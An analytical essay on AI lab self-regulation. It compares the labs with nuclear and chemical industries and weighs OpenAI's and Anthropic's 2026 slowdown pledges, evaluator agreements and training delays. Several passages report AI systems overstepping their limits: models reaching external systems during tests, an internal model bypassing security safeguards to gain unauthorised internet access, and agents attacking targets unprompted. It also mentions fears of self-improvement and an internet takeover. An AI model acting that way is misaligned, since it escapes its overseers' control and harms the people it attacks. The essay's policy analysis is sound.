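AI labs don't yet share a reputation the way nuclear utilities did. When OpenAI angered its users over the Pentagon deal, many of them installed Anthropic's chatbot. Trust in Google's Gemini rose in the same year that trust in xAI and Meta AI fell. A lab that gains customers from a rival's mistakes has little reason to prevent them. People do distrust "AI companies" as a group, though, and a disaster could quickly make the labs' reputations more dependent on one another, as Bhopal did for chemical companies, which had barely suffered from each other's accidents before then.

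Cooperation was also easier for nuclear utilities than it is for AI labs. Most utilities sold electricity in their own region at regulated prices, so they lost no customers by showing a neighbouring utility how to run a reactor. Labs compete directly for the same customers and researchers, and sharing a safety technique may reveal how a model works. King and Lenox note that competition law often prevents companies from punishing one another for breaking a joint agreement, which would also be a problem for labs.

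INPO could cover the whole American nuclear industry because nobody could run a commercial reactor without a federal licence. A similar association of American AI labs would leave out Chinese developers and anybody who modifies a model whose weights are public. If members slowed down to meet its standards, some customers could switch to a non-member's model, an option that a utility's customers did not have in 1980.

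Measurement is an even bigger difference. An unplanned reactor shutdown is easy to define, happens often enough to count and gives warning of worse accidents. Labs have no agreed equivalent. They can count successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but the total depends on how hard people try, and nobody knows how well it predicts a catastrophe. Anthropic couldn't establish from its biology tests whether its models were dangerous. INPO's inspectors had spent their careers in nuclear plants and knew what a well-run one looked like, but even embedded evaluators with full access to a lab can't draw on decades of experience with the systems they assess.

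AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO needed about five years to establish its authority, but reactors last for decades, so the plants it inspected in 1985 were mostly the same ones that had been running in 1980. Labs replace their leading models within months. An AI inspectorate that took five years to win the labs' respect would by then be inspecting very different systems from the ones it started with.

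The comparison is also too pessimistic, because leading AI labs published safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models before any accident on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island. The chemical industry waited almost five years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, and didn't require its members to get outside certification until 2005. The labs have therefore had more time to prepare, but they haven't had a shock like the one that led nuclear utilities to give inspectors real power over them.

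## The slowdown pledges of September to November 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training new models for safety reasons, which is the most serious kind of response a lab can make. Public alarm probably helps explain why so many AI leaders called for a slowdown in the same week of September. It explains the delays less well, because OpenAI's followed a security failure and Anthropic announced its own almost four weeks after the midterm elections.

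### The week that ended on September 12

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during tests. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. At least one lab had therefore begun to slow down before the outcry in September.

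Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, set off that outcry when he publicly resigned in the second week of September, warning that AI threatened humanity. Puel (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that several Anthropic employees warned of possible human extinction that week. Berkowitz described "a sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" and said the debate about AI safety reached the wider public that week.

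OpenAI had also just called for mandatory national safety rules. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, promised to seek international agreement on "determining when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI published the post a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown, so Amodei wasn't the first lab leader to raise the idea that month.

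*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Musk's support was the most surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though Anthropic is also a major customer for his data centres.

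### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He did not propose to stop training models, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast".

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and people might then lose the ability to understand or control the results. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

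Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Current models show these problems, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
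2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. It had made an earlier pledge, in 2023, to pause, but dropped it in February 2026. Puel overlooked that pledge in calling the September promise the first time a lab had promised to act alone, but did note that the measures were modest. The September promise was easier to keep than the earlier one, because letting evaluators in doesn't require a lab to stop doing anything.

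Amodei also set a limit on how far the United States should slow down. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies gave up more than their current lead. In January, according to Puel, he had thought this rivalry made any slowdown basically impossible.

### Sacks, Trump and Zuckerberg respond

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic late that Saturday to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Sacks was hardly trying to help AI safety, but his test was fair, because a company that believes its product is dangerous can act before a law forces it to.

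Two days later Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The labs' September statements therefore weren't an attempt to please the president. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed Trump's opposition, the profit motive and competition at home and abroad as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) likewise asked whether the move was a real turning point when other forces were still pushing for faster development. Global markets dipped on the Monday as investors considered how a slowdown would affect economies that relied on AI for growth, according to Olson.

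Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. The leaders' positions don't match the changes in public trust that Laughlin measured up to April. Meta AI and xAI had lost the most trust, but Musk endorsed pacing and Zuckerberg didn't. Hassabis also endorsed it, although Google's Gemini had gained trust.

Some critics accepted that AI was dangerous but objected to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition could make AI more harmful. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

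### What OpenAI did

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The incident is by far the best explanation for the delay, because a lab whose model has just escaped its restrictions has an urgent reason to fix them before training a stronger one, whatever the public thinks.

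OpenAI also put off going public. Altman told Fortune on Friday, September 11, that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Amodei's essay came out the next day, so it can't have prompted the decision, but Coxon's resignation and the anger in Congress could have.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for postponing its share sale. Investors had worried in April about its missed sales targets and large spending commitments, and a company in that position might prefer to wait for better results before opening its accounts to the public. But by postponing, OpenAI also gave up an early chance to raise money from public investors. Altman's argument reflects badly on Anthropic, which went ahead with its own share sale two months later.

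In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September Altman had called Amodei's proposal for such evaluators a "great idea" and promised to follow it, and OpenAI did so within about two months.

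On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control was both the reason to continue building AI and the reason to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They proposed "evolving limits" and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a piece of the same title.

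That is a little harsh, because a rule requiring proof of safeguards could stop a model. But OpenAI was proposing shared standards for the industry, and a limit that evolves with the technology may never make anyone wait. The essay is therefore much weaker evidence of a change in practice than the training delay.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR staff members employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

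METR has already published a finding that outsiders could not have made on their own. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This will alarm people worried about safety, although investors may well have welcomed it shortly before Anthropic's share sale.

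Olson reported that sceptics thought METR was too close to Anthropic for competitors to accept, but OpenAI then chose it as one of its four evaluators. The evaluators' limited power is a harder problem. Under the announced terms, they can inspect and publish but can't stop a training run, whereas nuclear power's peer inspectors could take a bad result to a utility's board.

Anthropic took its most expensive steps later. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next generation of models from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will use the time to protect the new models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

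Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, described several other changes:

- Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might become longer.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and some launches have slipped.
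- It moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months. More than 100 others are now moving, including several senior leaders.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The staff moves could be the most important of these, because they would be harder for Anthropic to reverse than a two-week wait would be to end. They also take people away from capabilities teams as well as adding them to safety teams. The number of security fixes is of little use without information about how serious the problems were.

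### How much is six weeks?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He also thinks American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay could use up 12–23% of that lead.

But six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

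The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. If METR's estimate applied to all of Anthropic's progress, and all of that progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much improvement as 92 weeks did at the earlier pace. Progress won't stop, because the delay affects only pre-training and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. Anthropic is moving more slowly than it planned, but it is probably still developing AI faster than it did in 2025.

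### The models released in November

Both labs also released stronger models that November. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available on November 9. It offered approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research a version of the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, called Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

These releases didn't break the September pledges. Altman had written on X that progress would remain rapid, though "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that safety measures were worth taking even if they had significant drawbacks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it would otherwise have moved. A lab that made this pledge could release a model on the day it had always planned and still claim to have slowed down.

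Releases also lag well behind training, so Anthropic's delay will show up in its products only in 2027. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause in general releases on November 30, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out. Either the pause began after that launch or Anthropic made an exception for it. The next general release will be a better test, because outsiders can see whether Anthropic has improved its filters first.

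### The six tests

The table applies the same tests used for earlier changes in safety practice. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen by May 2026, before any of these steps. The second column uses Laughlin's figures for the year to April because trust in particular companies is more informative.

| Step | Had trust in the lab fallen? | Reason given at the time | Cost to the lab | Can outsiders check? | Has it lasted? | Did a rival do the same? |
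|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays training, September | Yes, slightly | A security incident | Lost time, amount unclear | Hardly | Unclear | Anthropic, in November |
| OpenAI postpones its share sale, September | Yes, slightly | Too much safety work | Later access to public investors' money | Yes | Yes, so far | No, Anthropic listed |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, October | No, it rose slightly | To verify its pacing | Less secrecy | Yes, with narrow redactions | Too early to tell | OpenAI, in November |
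| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators, November | Yes, slightly | To support pacing | Less secrecy | Partly, within an agreed scope | Too early to tell | Anthropic, in October |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | No, it rose slightly | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks | Mainly through evaluators | At least until January | OpenAI, in September |
| Anthropic starts a 14-day wait, November | No, it rose slightly | To limit self-improvement | Two weeks' research use of each new model | Mainly through evaluators | An experiment | No clear equivalent |
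| Anthropic pauses general releases, November | No, it rose slightly | Filters need to improve | Delayed sales | Yes | Until the filters improve | No clear equivalent |

The delays' main strength is that they are costly to the labs, and their main weakness is that they are hard to verify. Outsiders can see that OpenAI hasn't sold shares, but they can't tell whether a training run would really have started in November. Embedded evaluators could eventually settle such questions, which is why Amodei called them the key step for checking any promise about pacing.

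Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic gives little evidence that falling trust caused their actions. OpenAI had lost some trust by April and Anthropic had gained some, yet Anthropic announced more changes. But the figures stop months before the September outcry, so either lab could have lost trust afterwards. Comparing them with labs under less pressure is also hard, because there is much less evidence of what Google and SpaceXAI did after endorsing the essay. Constantin noted that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's recent gains to AI's role in improving itself.

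### Incidents and staff pressure

The incidents explain OpenAI's training delay and much of Anthropic's change of direction. Amodei said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted Anthropic's delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". But in September he had given OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote then that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them".

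Staff pressure explains the timing of the September essay better than its contents. Coxon resigned days before Amodei published a detailed plan, part of which Anthropic was ready to adopt at once. Amodei had probably been working on the plan since before the resignation. Berkowitz thought the essay was "not necessarily" a direct response to it. The resignation may have led Amodei to publish sooner, or to write more forcefully, without being the reason for the plan.

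### Fear of a crackdown

Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away. Members of Congress were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. This pressure helps explain why four companies that rarely agree took the same position within nine hours. Each could hope to influence the coming rules by supporting a milder version of them.

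OpenAI's agreements with evaluators and Anthropic's training delay both came after the November 3 vote. By Sacks's own test, the accusation that the pledges were an "election-season psyop" now looks weak, because the labs should have lost interest after the vote if the pledges had been only an election tactic.

Fear of regulation could still have played a part, because the election made strict laws more likely. Democrats would take control of Congress in January, and Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing. A lab that expected Congress to demand evaluators and delays had good reason to introduce them first, while it could still choose the terms. The White House had also begun to favour some of these measures. Amodei wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's evaluators.

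Public opinion could have affected the labs through this fear, because politicians thought restraining AI would win votes and the labs knew it. But the effect of voters' distrust is difficult to separate from that of the incidents, which would have worried many members of Congress even if voters had liked the companies.

### Commercial advantage

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". This criticism applies more strongly to the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September than to the delay that Anthropic later imposed on itself. For example, a lab 13 weeks ahead of its rival would keep that lead if both stopped for six weeks, but its lead would fall to seven weeks if it stopped alone.

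A unilateral delay can still bring commercial benefits, such as a better reputation among customers and recruits. Anthropic needed a better reputation after the Center for AI Safety's statement of November 18, twelve days before the announcement, criticised it for dropping its commitments to pause. The statement could have influenced Amodei's decision or how he presented it, but it probably didn't start the shift towards safety, because Anthropic had already been moving staff to safety work for months.

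Amodei also announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He could have announced it before the sale if he had mainly wanted to impress investors with the company's caution, but he had a reason to wait if he thought it would frighten them. ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but there is no sign that investors punished Anthropic for slowing down.

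Amodei's proposals for Congress also don't look like a simple attempt to protect his company. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and he wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only its own advantage would probably ask for the opposite on both points. Still, these are positions in an essay, and Anthropic's critics say it has lobbied to weaken actual bills.

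### Sincere belief

Amodei may believe what he wrote. He has worked on AI risks since at least 2016, and the events he cites for changing his mind did happen between January and September. Even Gavin Baker, an investor who opposed giving a few people control over AI, wrote on X that Amodei was surely sincere, but added that the proposals would benefit Anthropic's business in the long term.

The belief that AI is dangerous can't explain the timing by itself, since Anthropic's leaders already held it when they dropped their pledge to pause in February. They needed a new reason to accept the disadvantages of slowing down. Amodei says that faster progress and the Hugging Face incident provided one, and the order of events supports him. Mowshowitz is more cautious about the company's record, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that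 circumstances sometimes force it to act in ways that aren't obvious.

Sincere belief is the best single explanation for the training delay in November, because no incident, law or boycott required it. It explains the joint endorsements in September less convincingly, because Musk and Altman could support Amodei in a short post without giving anything up, and both had political reasons to do so.

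### Did the warnings frighten the public?

The labs' warnings had little visible effect on national opinion. About the same share of adults thought AI was developing too fast two weeks after Amodei's essay as in February.

The warnings may have changed how strongly people felt, which that question doesn't measure, but AI remained a low priority for most people. The "public outrage" of September was therefore much more visible in Congress and the press than in the polls. Lab leaders might still have responded to it, because they hear from senators and journalists more often than from the general public.

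Much of that outrage also began inside the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger, and Anthropic's chief executive then said AI agents might soon take over the internet. Politicians and journalists spread the alarm and made it harder for the companies to ignore, but they were largely repeating what people who built the technology had told them.
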